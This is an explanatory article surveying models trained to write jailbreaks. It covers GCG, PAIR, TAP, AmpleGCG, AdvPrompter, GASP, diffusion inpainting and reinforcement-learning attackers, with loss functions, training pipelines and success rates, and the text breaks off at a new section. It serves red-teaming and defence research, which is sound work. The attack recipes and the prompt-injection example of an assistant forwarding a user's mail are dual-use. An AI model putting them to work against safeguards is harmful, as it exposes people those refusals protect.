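# Models trained to write jailbreaks: how they learn, what they cost, and how defenders use them

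## From searching for each attack to training a model that writes them

An attacker model is a language model trained to write prompts that make another language model break its rules. Researchers build them mostly for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weak points, but malicious users can build them too. The automated methods of 2023 searched for an attack on one harmful request at a time, starting over for each new one. Training an attacker model takes more computation up front, but the trained model can then write a new attack in seconds.

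### Jailbreaks, judges and access

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help in hurting people. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) counts a prompt as a jailbreak only if the model supplies the requested information, not if it answers on a related subject.

Prompt injection is a related attack in which text, often in third-party content such as a web page or an email, makes a model follow instructions its user or developer did not authorize. The output need not be harmful in itself. If an injected instruction makes an assistant forward its user's mail to a stranger, the assistant has written nothing a developer would train it to refuse, but it has followed an instruction from someone who had no authority to give it.

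The model under attack is the target, and a judge decides whether the attack worked. Early judges were crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of about thirty stock refusal phrases, so even gibberish would count. Later judges are mostly classifiers or language models. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) had three experts label 100 pairs of prompts and responses, then compared six judges with the experts' majority verdict. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, agreed 76% of the time and missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, but it mistook only 7% of the failed attacks for jailbreaks, against 16% for GPT-4. The team chose Llama Guard because they preferred undercounting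 jailbreaks to overcounting them.

Some researchers still distrust language-model judges. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) chose not to use them, arguing that their accuracy can fall to chance under adversarial conditions. They instead measured how closely a response resembles a reference answer, but they concede that some reference answers may themselves be refusals.

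The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of requests, for which the judge records a success. ASR@k counts a request as a success if any of k attempts succeeds, so it can be far higher than the rate for a single attempt.

Attackers also differ in their access to the target model. With white-box access, they have the target's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how changing the input would change the output. With black-box access, they can only send text and read the reply. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) uses an intermediate "graybox" setting, in which the attacker also sees the probabilities the target assigns to its output. An attacker with transfer-only access cannot use the target while developing the attack, so they must develop it on another model and hope it also works on the target.

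### Searching afresh for every request

The best-known white-box search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. It leaves the harmful request x as it is and appends an adversarial suffix s, a string chosen to make the target comply. The quantity to minimize is

$$L(x,s) = -\log p(y \mid x, s),$$

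where p is the target's probability and y is the opening of a reply that agrees to the request. The loss covers only the opening because a model that has begun to agree will usually carry on.

This loss is hard to minimize because a suffix consists of tokens, the words and word fragments in a model's fixed vocabulary, and a token can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel can. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacement tokens at each position. It then runs the target model on a random batch of these single-token swaps, keeps the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats the whole step hundreds of times. According to Chao and colleagues, this takes about 256,000 queries per request and 1.8 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

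Published success rates for GCG vary widely even against the same target, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Mehrotra and colleagues quote 54% from Chao and colleagues' experiments, while Chao and colleagues' main results give 2%. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) measured 20% on one set of requests and 1% on a set they had deliberately made harder. Both the requests and the judges differed, so an ASR means very little unless both are reported with it.

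Chao and colleagues' own method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), needs only black-box access. The attacker is an ordinary language model that is given instructions but no special training. It writes a prompt, the target answers, and the judge scores the answer. If the attempt failed, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the score, and tries again. PAIR stops at 90 queries per request. Against Vicuna, an open chat model, it took 34 seconds and about three cents on average, and succeeded on 88% of requests. Its success rate was 48% on GPT-4, 4% on Llama-2 and zero on Claude 2. PAIR's prompts are ordinary prose, while GCG's suffixes look like noise, so a filter that rejects improbable text affects PAIR less. On Vicuna, such a filter cut GCG's success rate from 56% to 3% and PAIR's from 88% to 81%.

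Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), from Mehrotra and colleagues, adds branching and early pruning to PAIR. The attacker writes several variants at each step, and an evaluator model discards those that have drifted off the request before they are sent to the target. After the target answers, TAP keeps only the best-scoring variants for the next round. On GPT-4o, this raised the success rate from PAIR's 78% to 94% and cut the average number of queries from about 40 to 16. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Removing branching lowered success to 48%, while removing early pruning lowered it to 72% and raised the average to 55 queries.

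These rates are out of date, since the targets were chat models from 2023 and 2024 that their makers have replaced. Some defences have also improved. Mohammedalamen and colleagues highlight an Anthropic safeguard that withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempted jailbreaks. The search loop is still in use; for example, *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) builds on TAP.

Two findings from the PAIR experiments suggest where a more efficient method might come from. PAIR succeeded most often on the first or second query, with diminishing returns after that. Success also depended heavily on the attacker model. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time with Mixtral (an open model) as the attacker and 69% with GPT-3.5, perhaps because GPT-3.5's own safety training interfered. The attacker's first guesses therefore seem to matter more than its refinements. Yet PAIR starts every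 request with an empty conversation history, so the attacker loses whatever it learned about the target on the previous request.

### Amortization

To amortize a cost is to spread it out. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces the term to statistical inference, where researchers kept having to solve near-identical optimization problems and began training networks to predict the answers. Per-prompt optimization solves one problem for each request x:

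$$s^{*}(x) \in \arg\min_{s} L(x,s).$$

Amortization instead trains a generator $q_\theta(s \mid x)$, a model with weights θ that outputs suffixes when given a request, and trains it once, over many requests:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q_\theta(s \mid x)}\big[\,L(x,s)\,\big].$$

Here p(x) is the distribution of training requests, and the two expectations are averages over those requests and over the generator's samples. The same formula covers attackers that rewrite the whole prompt, in which case s is the rewritten prompt. After training, the attacker produces an attack on a new request by sampling from q. Paulus and colleagues describe their attacker as an instance of amortized optimization. They report that it generates a suffix in one to two seconds, while earlier searches took 20 minutes to several hours.

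This can only work if the solutions to different requests have something in common. There was already some evidence that they do, because Zou and colleagues had found universal suffixes, single strings that work on many requests. One search for a universal suffix serves many requests, but the string cannot adapt to any of them, and Paulus and colleagues built their generator to remove that limitation. The distribution p(x) also matters, because the formula does not guarantee good attacks on requests unlike those in training.

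Amos separates two design choices that recur in work on attackers. The first is whether the model still uses the objective after training. A fully amortized model answers immediately, while a semi-amortized model still runs a search, as an attacker does when it reads the target's replies and revises its attempt. The second choice is the training signal. Regression-based training imitates solutions that a slower method has already found, while objective-based training scores the model's own outputs. Imitation is difficult when a problem has many good solutions, as jailbreaking does. One remedy Amos mentions is to have the model predict a distribution over solutions, which language models already do.

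The price of speed is the amortization gap, the loss of quality on a single request compared with direct optimization:

$$\text{gap}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q_\theta(s \mid x)}\big[L(x,s)\big] - \min_{s} L(x,s).$$

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, defined and measured the gap for networks that model images. They compared the network's one-shot answer for each image with the answer from optimizing for that image alone. The gap made up about half of the total inference error on handwritten digits and over 70% on a simplified version of CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs. A larger network narrowed the gap on the two easier datasets but did not close it.

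For jailbreaks, the true minimum is unknown because GCG finds a good suffix without guaranteeing that it is the best one. A trained generator can therefore beat the search it is supposed to approximate. Amos notes that an amortized optimizer may do better where a gradient-based one does badly from scratch, because it draws on other instances of the problem.

Repeated sampling also makes up for a mediocre generator. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) argues for sampling prompts from a generative model instead of searching for them. If each independent sample succeeds with probability α, then at least one of N samples succeeds with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^N$. With α at 5%, sixty samples give about a 95% chance of at least one success. But α varies between requests, and more sampling doesn't help when α is zero.

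### Precursors in image classification

Researchers were training networks to produce attacks before chat models existed. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, with small changes that cause a classifier to mislabel it. The stronger early methods ran a separate optimization for each image. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network to output the altered image in one pass. Their loss had two terms, one that kept the new image close to the original and one that pushed the classifier towards a chosen wrong label. They froze the classifier's weights and passed gradients back through it into the attacking network. Once trained, the attacking network needed no access to the classifier.

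On handwritten digits, one of their designs succeeded on 69% of images under a strict penalty for departing from the original image. Under a loose penalty it succeeded on 96%, but the results looked visibly less like the originals. The attacks transferred poorly to other classifiers. A network that fooled the classifier it was trained against 82.5% of the time fooled four others between 8% and 29% of the time. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), which reviews the method, notes that training against several classifiers at once improves transfer.

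*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, which added a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish altered images from real ones. Training against the discriminator pushes the generator towards natural-looking output. AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial images in under 0.01 seconds, while optimization took more than three hours. The AdvGAN figure excludes the time spent training the generator.

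Xiao and colleagues also attacked classifiers they could only query, by training a local copy of each on its outputs and attacking the copy. Against two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the attack succeeded 10% and 13% of the time when the copy was trained once on ordinary images, and 79% and 82% of the time when they kept retraining it on the generator's latest outputs. A copy that behaves like the target on normal inputs can apparently still behave differently under attack.

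### What changes when the output is text

An image generator outputs numbers that can vary smoothly, so training can propagate the classifier's error back through the pixels to adjust the generator. But a language model outputs discrete tokens, and the gradient can't pass back through the choice of a token. Paulus and colleagues also note that gradients become unstable when a model writes token by token and each choice feeds into the next.

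Other parts of the image method also have to change. Image attacks keep the altered image close to the original, which has no direct equivalent for prompts. TAP instead checks that a rewritten prompt keeps the original request, and Paulus and colleagues penalize suffixes that a separate language model rates as improbable. Success is also harder to establish, because a judge has to decide whether a jailbreak worked, whereas a classifier's wrong label is obvious. The judge's mistakes then become part of the attacker's training signal. However, a text attacker can start from a pretrained language model that already writes fluently, and PAIR shows that such a model is a moderately good attacker before any training for the task.

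Without the direct gradient, two ways of training remain. The first is reinforcement learning, which uses the judge's verdict as the reward and needs no gradient through the target. Baluja and Fischer had suggested this for black-box classifiers in a footnote, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues name a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues as one of the first to do it with a language model as the attacker. The second is to find successful attacks by search and then train a model to imitate them. *KDA* (2025) describes the learned-generator approach this way and cites AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter, both from 2024, as examples.

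## Training attackers on attacks already found

Training a model to imitate successful attacks is ordinary supervised learning. The simplest version uses the target's replies only to choose which attacks go into the training set.

### AmpleGCG and the suffixes that GCG throws away

GCG tries a very large number of suffixes and returns the one with the lowest loss. To check whether this was a sensible way to choose, Liao and Sun tested every candidate from the search for one request to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Lower-loss suffixes succeeded more often, but some with very low losses failed, and many with higher losses worked.

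The reason lies in how the loss adds up over the opening of the desired reply:

$$L(x,s) = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, s, y_{<t}).$$

Each term in the loss assumes that the target has already written the earlier tokens of that reply. A suffix can therefore reach a low total loss even if the first token remains unlikely. When the target generates its own reply, it starts with a word of refusal and continues refusing, so the low loss on later tokens doesn't help the attack.

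Keeping all the candidates raised the success rate on 30 requests from 20% to 77% on Llama-2, and from 93% to 100% on Vicuna-7B. The comparison is uneven because a request now counts as broken if any of a huge number of suffixes works. But it does show that successful suffixes are common. For each request it broke, the search generated an average of about 12,000 distinct successful suffixes on Llama-2 and 46,000 on Vicuna, although many differ by only a token or two.

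With so many right answers, and a loss that ranks them badly, there is little sense in training a model to predict the single best suffix. Liao and Sun instead trained AmpleGCG to model the whole distribution of successful ones. If C(x) is the set of candidates that the search produced for request x, and J(x,s) is 1 when the judge counts the target's reply as a success, then the training set and the objective are

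$$S(x) = \{\, s \in C(x) : J(x,s) = 1 \,\}, \qquad \max_{\theta} \sum_{x} \sum_{s \in S(x)} \log q_\theta(s \mid x).$$

The second expression is maximum likelihood, the standard objective for language models. It heavily penalizes a generator that gives almost no probability to a suffix in the training set, so it pushes the generator to cover many kinds of successful suffixes.

The requests came from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. Liao and Sun ran the search on 445 of them and kept a suffix only if a list of refusal phrases and a classifier both indicated success. For 127 requests, no candidate broke Llama-2. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on the other 318.

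AmpleGCG jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 83% of 100 test requests with 50 suffixes per request, and on 99% with 200. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 1%, or 16% if every candidate suffix from its search is counted. The test set was deliberately harder for GCG, with 56 requests drawn from the 127 on which its search had failed. AmpleGCG succeeded on 96% of those 56 with 100 suffixes each, and on all of them with 1,000.

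AmpleGCG thus beat GCG, the method it learned from, as Amos had said can happen when a model draws on other instances of a problem. This was possible largely because suffixes work on requests other than the ones they were made for. Liao and Sun also ran GCG on many requests at once and kept 257 universal suffixes, which broke 80% of the hard requests and 94% of the full test set, not far behind AmpleGCG. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made 1,200 suffixes against Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes broke at least 2% of the 741, and their strength varied widely.

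AmpleGCG also produced suffixes that were not in the search's output. With 200 suffixes per request, it succeeded on 99% of requests from a different benchmark, MaliciousInstruct. A generator trained on Llama-2 data succeeded 72% of the time on average against the open models Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B.

### More data, a stricter judge and a smaller model

Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AmpleGCG-Plus*, varied the training method to see which parts mattered. They first tested whether pretraining on natural language makes it harder for a model to learn to write gibberish suffixes, and found that it helps. With the original training sample, a pretrained Llama-2-7B reached 93% success at 100 suffixes, against 78% for the same architecture trained from scratch.

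They then replaced the original sample of 200 suffixes per request with all the successes in the data, about 100 times as many, which raised the pretrained model's rate from 93% to 96%. Finally, they filtered the data with a stricter judge, which removed about 1.6 million pairs of requests and suffixes, and the rate rose to 99%. The validation set had only 50 requests, so each three-point gain amounts to one or two requests. Only the effect of pretraining is large enough to be clear from this experiment.

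A stricter evaluation gives a better measure of the overall improvement, because the original classifier often counted harmless replies as successful attacks if they weren't refusals. When Kumar and colleagues required a second judge to agree, AmpleGCG's success rate on Llama-2 with 100 suffixes fell from 93% to 81%, while AmpleGCG-Plus scored 90%. The gap was wider on MaliciousInstruct, where AmpleGCG scored 79% and AmpleGCG-Plus scored 96%.

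Most individual suffixes still failed. AmpleGCG-Plus produced about seven distinct successes per request in 100 attempts. If every suffix had a 7% chance of working on every request, all 100 attempts on a request would almost never fail, so the remaining failures suggest that the chance is much lower on some requests than on others.

*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026), the newest model in this line, generates suffixes without using the request. It is a small network, a variational autoencoder, trained on 1,686 GCG suffixes found on three families of open models. It learns to compress each suffix into a short vector of numbers and rebuild it, then generates new suffixes from random vectors. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, which wasn't one of the source models, SALSA succeeded on 5% of requests with one suffix, 48% with 15 and 96% with 100. AmpleGCG-Plus reached 99%, but it had been trained on suffixes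 from that model. SALSA's results weaken the argument for fitting each suffix to its request, at least when the suffixes are gibberish.

### AdvPrompter, which makes its own training data

AmpleGCG needs the expensive search to finish before training can begin. AdvPrompter, from Paulus and colleagues, runs a cheaper search during training and uses the generator to guide it. The loss also has a second part, which favours readable suffixes:

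$$\mathcal{L}(x,s) = -\sum_{t} \frac{1}{t} \log p(y_t \mid x,s,y_{<t}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{t} \log p_0(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}).$$

The first sum is GCG's loss with more weight on the early tokens of the reply, which addresses the failure Liao and Sun found. In the second sum, p₀ is an ordinary pretrained language model, so a suffix that reads like a natural continuation of the request makes this sum smaller. The constant λ sets the weight given to readability.

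Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the generator builds a suffix for each request token by token. It proposes likely next tokens, and the algorithm tries each proposal on the target, favours those with a low loss and continues from there, keeping several partial suffixes alive in case the best-looking one leads nowhere. An extra term in the search objective keeps the finished suffix probable under the generator, which makes it easier to learn. In the second step, the generator trains on the suffixes that the search has found:

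$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{x} \log q_\theta\big(s(x) \mid x\big),$$

where s(x) is the suffix found for x. The improved generator then makes better proposals for the next search. Early in training, its suffixes were worse than those of AutoDAN, an optimizer that uses gradients to write readable suffixes. By the end they had caught up or pulled ahead.

In Amos's terms, AdvPrompter combines both training signals. Its overall goal is to lower the loss of the generator's own outputs, but each update trains the generator to imitate a better suffix that the search has just found.

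The reported speed-up of about 800 times is relative to AutoDAN and excludes training time, which was about 16 hours on two A100s for a target with seven billion parameters. Paulus and colleagues also used the trained generator to suggest tokens to AutoDAN. This hybrid still had to run a new search for each request, but it was about ten times faster than AutoDAN alone and succeeded about as often or more often.

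AdvPrompter's success rate depends heavily on the target model. Given ten attempts per request on held-out AdvBench requests, it broke Mistral-7B 96% of the time, Vicuna-7B 87.5% and Llama-2-7B-Chat only 8%. With a single attempt, its rate on Vicuna was 33%, compared with 63% for one universal AutoDAN suffix. Its advantage on Vicuna comes from being able to retry with little compute, and even the base model without fine-tuning broke more requests when given more attempts. *LIAR* (2024) builds on that observation by skipping fine-tuning, sampling many suffixes from an unmodified model and keeping the best.

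These rates come from a keyword judge, which sometimes counted the target's harmless answer as a success when the suffix had changed the meaning of the request. A stricter judge based on GPT-4 lowered the ten-attempt rate from 87.5% to 73% on Vicuna and from 96% to 85.5% on Mistral.

The readability term kept AdvPrompter's suffixes readable on the easier targets. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text, and lower values usually mean more natural prose. AdvPrompter's suffixes for Vicuna-7B had an average perplexity of 12, against 76 for AutoDAN and over 90,000 for GCG. On Llama-2, suffixes from the version of AdvPrompter that succeeded most often had a perplexity of 159, and Kumar and colleagues found that AdvPrompter's suffixes for this target could still look unnatural. There is apparently a trade-off between readability and success when the target is hard to break.

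### GASP and adaptation from replies alone

*GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) splits training into a general stage and a target-specific one. In the general stage, a separate language model without safety training writes fluent suffixes for AdvBench requests, and the generator learns to imitate them. This stage only teaches the generator roughly what a readable jailbreak looks like, since the suffixes are not tested on any particular target.

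The second stage adapts the generator to one target, using only the target's text replies. For each request, the generator writes a pool of suffixes, and GASP represents each as a vector taken from the generator's internal activations. Bayesian optimization then selects which suffixes to try. It fits a statistical model that predicts a suffix's score from its vector and estimates how uncertain that prediction is, then picks a suffix that looks likely to score well or to improve the model. The target answers, a judge scores the answer on 21 criteria, and the score refines the model's predictions for the next pick. Each chosen point maps back to the nearest suffix in the pool, so although Basani and Zhang describe this as a search through a continuous space, the procedure mostly saves queries and can't find a suffix that the generator hasn't already written.

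The generator then trains on the ranked results. If s₊ is the best suffix for a request and s₋ a worse one, the loss has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, -\log q_\theta(s_+ \mid x) + \lambda\, \ell_{\mathrm{OR}}(x, s_+, s_-) \,\big],$$

where the first term is imitation and the second penalizes the generator unless it favours s₊ over s₋. GASP therefore learns from failed attacks as well, which AmpleGCG's filter discards. This stage matters a great deal. Without it, the generator did badly even against Mistral and Falcon, two of the easier targets.

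Basani and Zhang tested GASP and a warm-started AdvPrompter on 100 requests unlike those in training. With ten attempts and an independent judge, StrongREJECT, GASP jailbroke Mistral-7B 84% of the time, Llama-3-8B 34% and Llama-2-7B 31%. AdvPrompter's rates were 71%, 8% and 4%. Under the judge that had guided its training, GASP's success rate on Llama-3 was 71%, about twice the independent figure. An attacker trained against a judge may learn what that judge rewards, so the independent figures are safer to rely on.

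GASP's lead was also much smaller on established benchmarks. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, AdvPrompter was slightly ahead on both targets tested, even when scored by GASP's judge: 76% to 72% on Mistral and 39% to 38% on Llama-2. GASP has a clearer advantage in readability. In a survey of 52 people, mostly students, 79% found its prompts the easiest to read, and 16% chose AdvPrompter's.

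### Diffusion models that fill in the prompt

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can easily sample a response to a prompt. An attacker needs to do the reverse and find a prompt that leads to a given response. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* does this with a diffusion language model, which starts from a sequence of blanks and fills them in over several passes, in no fixed order. The model trains on prompts and responses together, so it learns their joint distribution and can generate a prompt from a response as well as a response from a prompt.

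The attack, called inpainting, holds the desired response y* fixed and has the model fill in the prompt before it. By Bayes' rule, this samples from

$$p_\theta(x \mid y^*) = \frac{p_\theta(x, y^*)}{p_\theta(y^*)},$$

so prompts come up in proportion to how often the model expects them to appear with that response. No one has to collect jailbreaks, train an attacker or query the target while writing the attacks. The cost was amortized when someone trained the diffusion model for other purposes. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, calls this baseline "now nearly free" and argues that any new diffusion-based attacker must show what it adds.

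The theory behind the attack relies on two assumptions. The diffusion model must be close to some reference distribution q of prompts and responses, within a distance ε₁, and the target's behaviour must be close to the same reference, within ε₂. Let S with subscript r be the set of prompts whose responses under q have an expected harmfulness of at least r. The chance α that one sampled prompt reaches harmfulness τ on the target then satisfies

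$$\alpha \;\geq\; q\big(S_{\tau+\varepsilon_2} \mid y^*\big) - \varepsilon_1.$$

Safety training is meant to move the target away from the reference on harmful prompts, which makes ε₂ large and can make the bound too weak to guarantee anything. According to the paper, the target needs to be close to the reference only on the prompts that still work. That is reasonable, but experiments would have to show whether enough of those prompts remain.

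With 2,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, inpainting broke Phi-4-mini, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on every behaviour. It also broke three versions of Llama-3-8B with extra training against jailbreaks, on 98%, 100% and 88% of behaviours. Most of the rival methods had far fewer attempts, which makes them hard to compare. The best control is a method that tries 2,000 random changes to the spelling and layout of each request. It matched inpainting on the ordinary models but broke the hardened ones on only 6%, 77% and 2% of behaviours, so the number of attempts can't fully explain inpainting's success.

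Two further results fit the theory. Diffusion models trained on more text did better against the hardened targets. Diffusion models fine-tuned to answer questions did poorly as attackers, apparently because that training weakens their ability to work backwards from a response. The paper therefore suggests that developers release only the fine-tuned versions.

### The methods side by side

The success rates below were measured on small models from 2023 to 2025 and may not apply to newer models. The judges, requests and numbers of attempts also differ, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods.

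| Method | Access to the target | Training data | Readability | Success on open-weight targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG, 2024 | White-box for the search, on the target or a substitute | Successful GCG suffixes for 318 requests | Gibberish | Llama-2-7B: 90% at 200 attempts, two judges |
| AmpleGCG-Plus, 2024 | Same as AmpleGCG | About 100 times more suffixes, with a stricter filter | Gibberish | Llama-2-7B: 95% at 200 attempts, two judges |
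| AdvPrompter, 2024 | Graybox during training | Suffixes found during training | Fluent on easy targets, less so on Llama-2 | Llama-2-7B: 8% at 10 attempts, or 46% with a warm start, keyword judge |
| GASP, 2024 | Black-box during training | Generic suffixes, then suffixes ranked by the target's replies | Fluent | Llama-2-7B: 31% at 10 attempts, StrongREJECT |
| Inpainting, 2025 | None | No attack data, only general text | Perplexity close to that of ordinary prompts | Llama-3-8B: 100% at 2,000 attempts, and 88–100% on hardened versions, StrongREJECT |
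| SALSA, 2026 | White-box on other models, none on the target | 1,686 GCG suffixes from three model families | Gibberish | Llama-2-13B: 96% at 100 attempts, one classifier |

### Where imitation breaks

Rajput and Subramanyam prove a simple result about imitation. Let Succ(r) be the average chance that a suffix drawn from a distribution r breaks a randomly chosen request. For a generator q and the corpus A it trained on,

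$$|\mathrm{Succ}(q) - \mathrm{Succ}(A)| \;\leq\; \mathrm{TV}(q, A),$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. They offer this as a reason to expect a good imitator to work nearly as well as its corpus. But the inequality also holds in the other direction. A faithful imitator can't do much better than its corpus on an average attempt, and if the corpus is useless against a new target, the generator will be nearly useless too.

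Kumar and colleagues saw this when they used AmpleGCG-Plus to attack a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat protected by circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The generator had been trained on suffixes that worked against the undefended model. With 200 suffixes per request, it succeeded on none of the 100 test requests and only 10 of the 520 in AdvBench. Of the 65 suffixes that worked, 43 were not in the training data, so the generator could go a little beyond its examples.

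The defended model may well have had other weaknesses. Inpainting broke a circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B on all 100 behaviours it tried. That was a different model, and the attack had ten times as many attempts, but the contrast suggests that AmpleGCG-Plus missed weaknesses because it searched among the gibberish suffixes that GCG happens to find.

A generator also depends on the models used to produce its training corpus. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG to optimize prompt injections on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. Suffixes made for single tasks succeeded 61% of the time on the original model and about 25% on a larger Qwen3 model, and they mostly failed outside the Qwen family. Rajput and Subramanyam mixed suffixes from three families to reduce this dependence, although about three quarters of their corpus came from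 one model. They expect to need new suffixes and retraining as developers change their alignment methods.

If the judge that filters the corpus accepts vague answers, the generator also learns to produce suffixes that get vague answers. Rajput and Subramanyam had four researchers rate a small sample of replies that an automatic judge had marked as successes, 20 obtained by SALSA and 20 by AmpleGCG-Plus. On a five-point scale for relevance to the request, SALSA's replies averaged 4.6 and AmpleGCG-Plus's averaged 3.6. Many of the AmpleGCG-Plus replies engaged only loosely with the request or gave little usable detail.

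AdvPrompter does not rely on a fixed corpus, but it has trouble getting started on a hard target. Its search considers only tokens to which the generator already assigns high probability, and if almost none of those lead to a successful attack, the generator has little to learn from. This would explain its 8% success rate on Llama-2. When Paulus and colleagues first trained the generator on suffixes found against Vicuna-13B, its success rate on Llama-2 rose to 46%.

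Trained attackers may also do worse on unfamiliar requests, though the evidence is harder to interpret. According to GASP's judge, AdvPrompter broke Llama-2 on 51% of AdvBench requests but only 7% of Basani and Zhang's new ones. Basani and Zhang attribute the general drop in performance to the new requests being unlike the training data. But GCG's success rate also fell, from 46% to 5%, and GCG isn't trained on any requests, so the new requests may simply have been harder.

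Inpainting also has a corpus in a sense, the general text its model was trained on, and defenders can sample from the same model. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, trained targets to resist prompts drawn from a diffusion model, and *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* reports that this substantially reduces inpainting's success. To address the limits of a fixed attacker, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, trained the diffusion model on its own results. They scored its prompts against the target, trained it to prefer the better ones, and repeated the process with fresh samples. Over several cycles, the attacker began to succeed on requests where its earlier versions had failed.

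## Training attackers by reward

Limbach and colleagues' diffusion attacker improved by training on its own scored attempts, and reinforcement learning mostly works the same way. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the training algorithm changes the attacker's weights so that high-scoring prompts become more likely. The updated attacker then writes new prompts, and the process repeats. Nobody has to collect successful attacks first, and the attacker can go beyond the kinds of attack that an earlier search found. But it has to succeed occasionally, because otherwise it can't learn anything from the scores.

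### The objective

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained an attacker this way before ChatGPT existed, and later work has mostly kept the form of their objective. As before, let q be the attacker, p the target and x a harmful request. If R(x,y) is the judge's score for the reply y, the attacker's weights θ should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\; y \sim p(\cdot \mid x,s)}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

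A prompt scores only if the target complies, so the expected score term discourages the attacker from writing prompts that merely look like attacks. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker's distribution over prompts has drifted from that of q₀, the model that training started from. The constant β sets the size of this penalty.

Without the penalty, the attacker would do best to find the one highest-scoring prompt for each request and write nothing else. It would also have no reason to keep its prompts readable. The penalty makes both kinds of drift expensive. With both terms in place, the best possible attacker is

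$$q^{*}(s \mid x) \;\propto\; q_0(s \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\bar{R}(x,s)/\beta\big),$$

where R̄ is the average score that prompt s earns. Each prompt keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. A small β lets the best prompts crowd out the rest, while a large one leaves the attacker close to where it began.

The update needs no gradient through the target, because

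$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(s \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the gradient for imitation, with each prompt weighted by its score. If scores are only 0 or 1, a single update trains the attacker to imitate its own successful prompts. The examples come from the attacker itself and change as it improves, unlike those in AmpleGCG's training. Most algorithms also subtract a typical score from R, so that below-average prompts become less likely.

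### Red-teaming a chatbot with a copy of itself

Perez and colleagues attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and their attacker was the same model with a different prompt. The task was easier than jailbreaking because the attacker didn't have to get a harmful request past a refusal. It only had to write an opening question, and a smaller classifier estimated the probability r that the chatbot's reply was offensive. The reward was −log(1−r), which rises ever faster as r approaches 1.

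The team built up to reinforcement learning in stages. They first prompted the attacker for 500,000 questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies. They then used the successful questions as examples in the attacker's prompt and, separately, as data for supervised fine-tuning. Both raised the success rate somewhat. Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned attacker, so there were already successes to learn from.

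With the weakest of three drift penalties, the trained attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had settled on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The penalty is meant to prevent this kind of collapse, and here it was too weak. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

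Automated and human attackers also produced different questions. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human dataset. Perez and colleagues traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in Gopher's training text, which suggests removing such copies before training.

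An untrained attacker that succeeds 3.7% of the time gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes to learn from. Later chat models refuse most harmful requests outright, so successes are much rarer, and much of the work since 2022 has tried to train attackers despite this scarcity.

### Scoring attempts against one another

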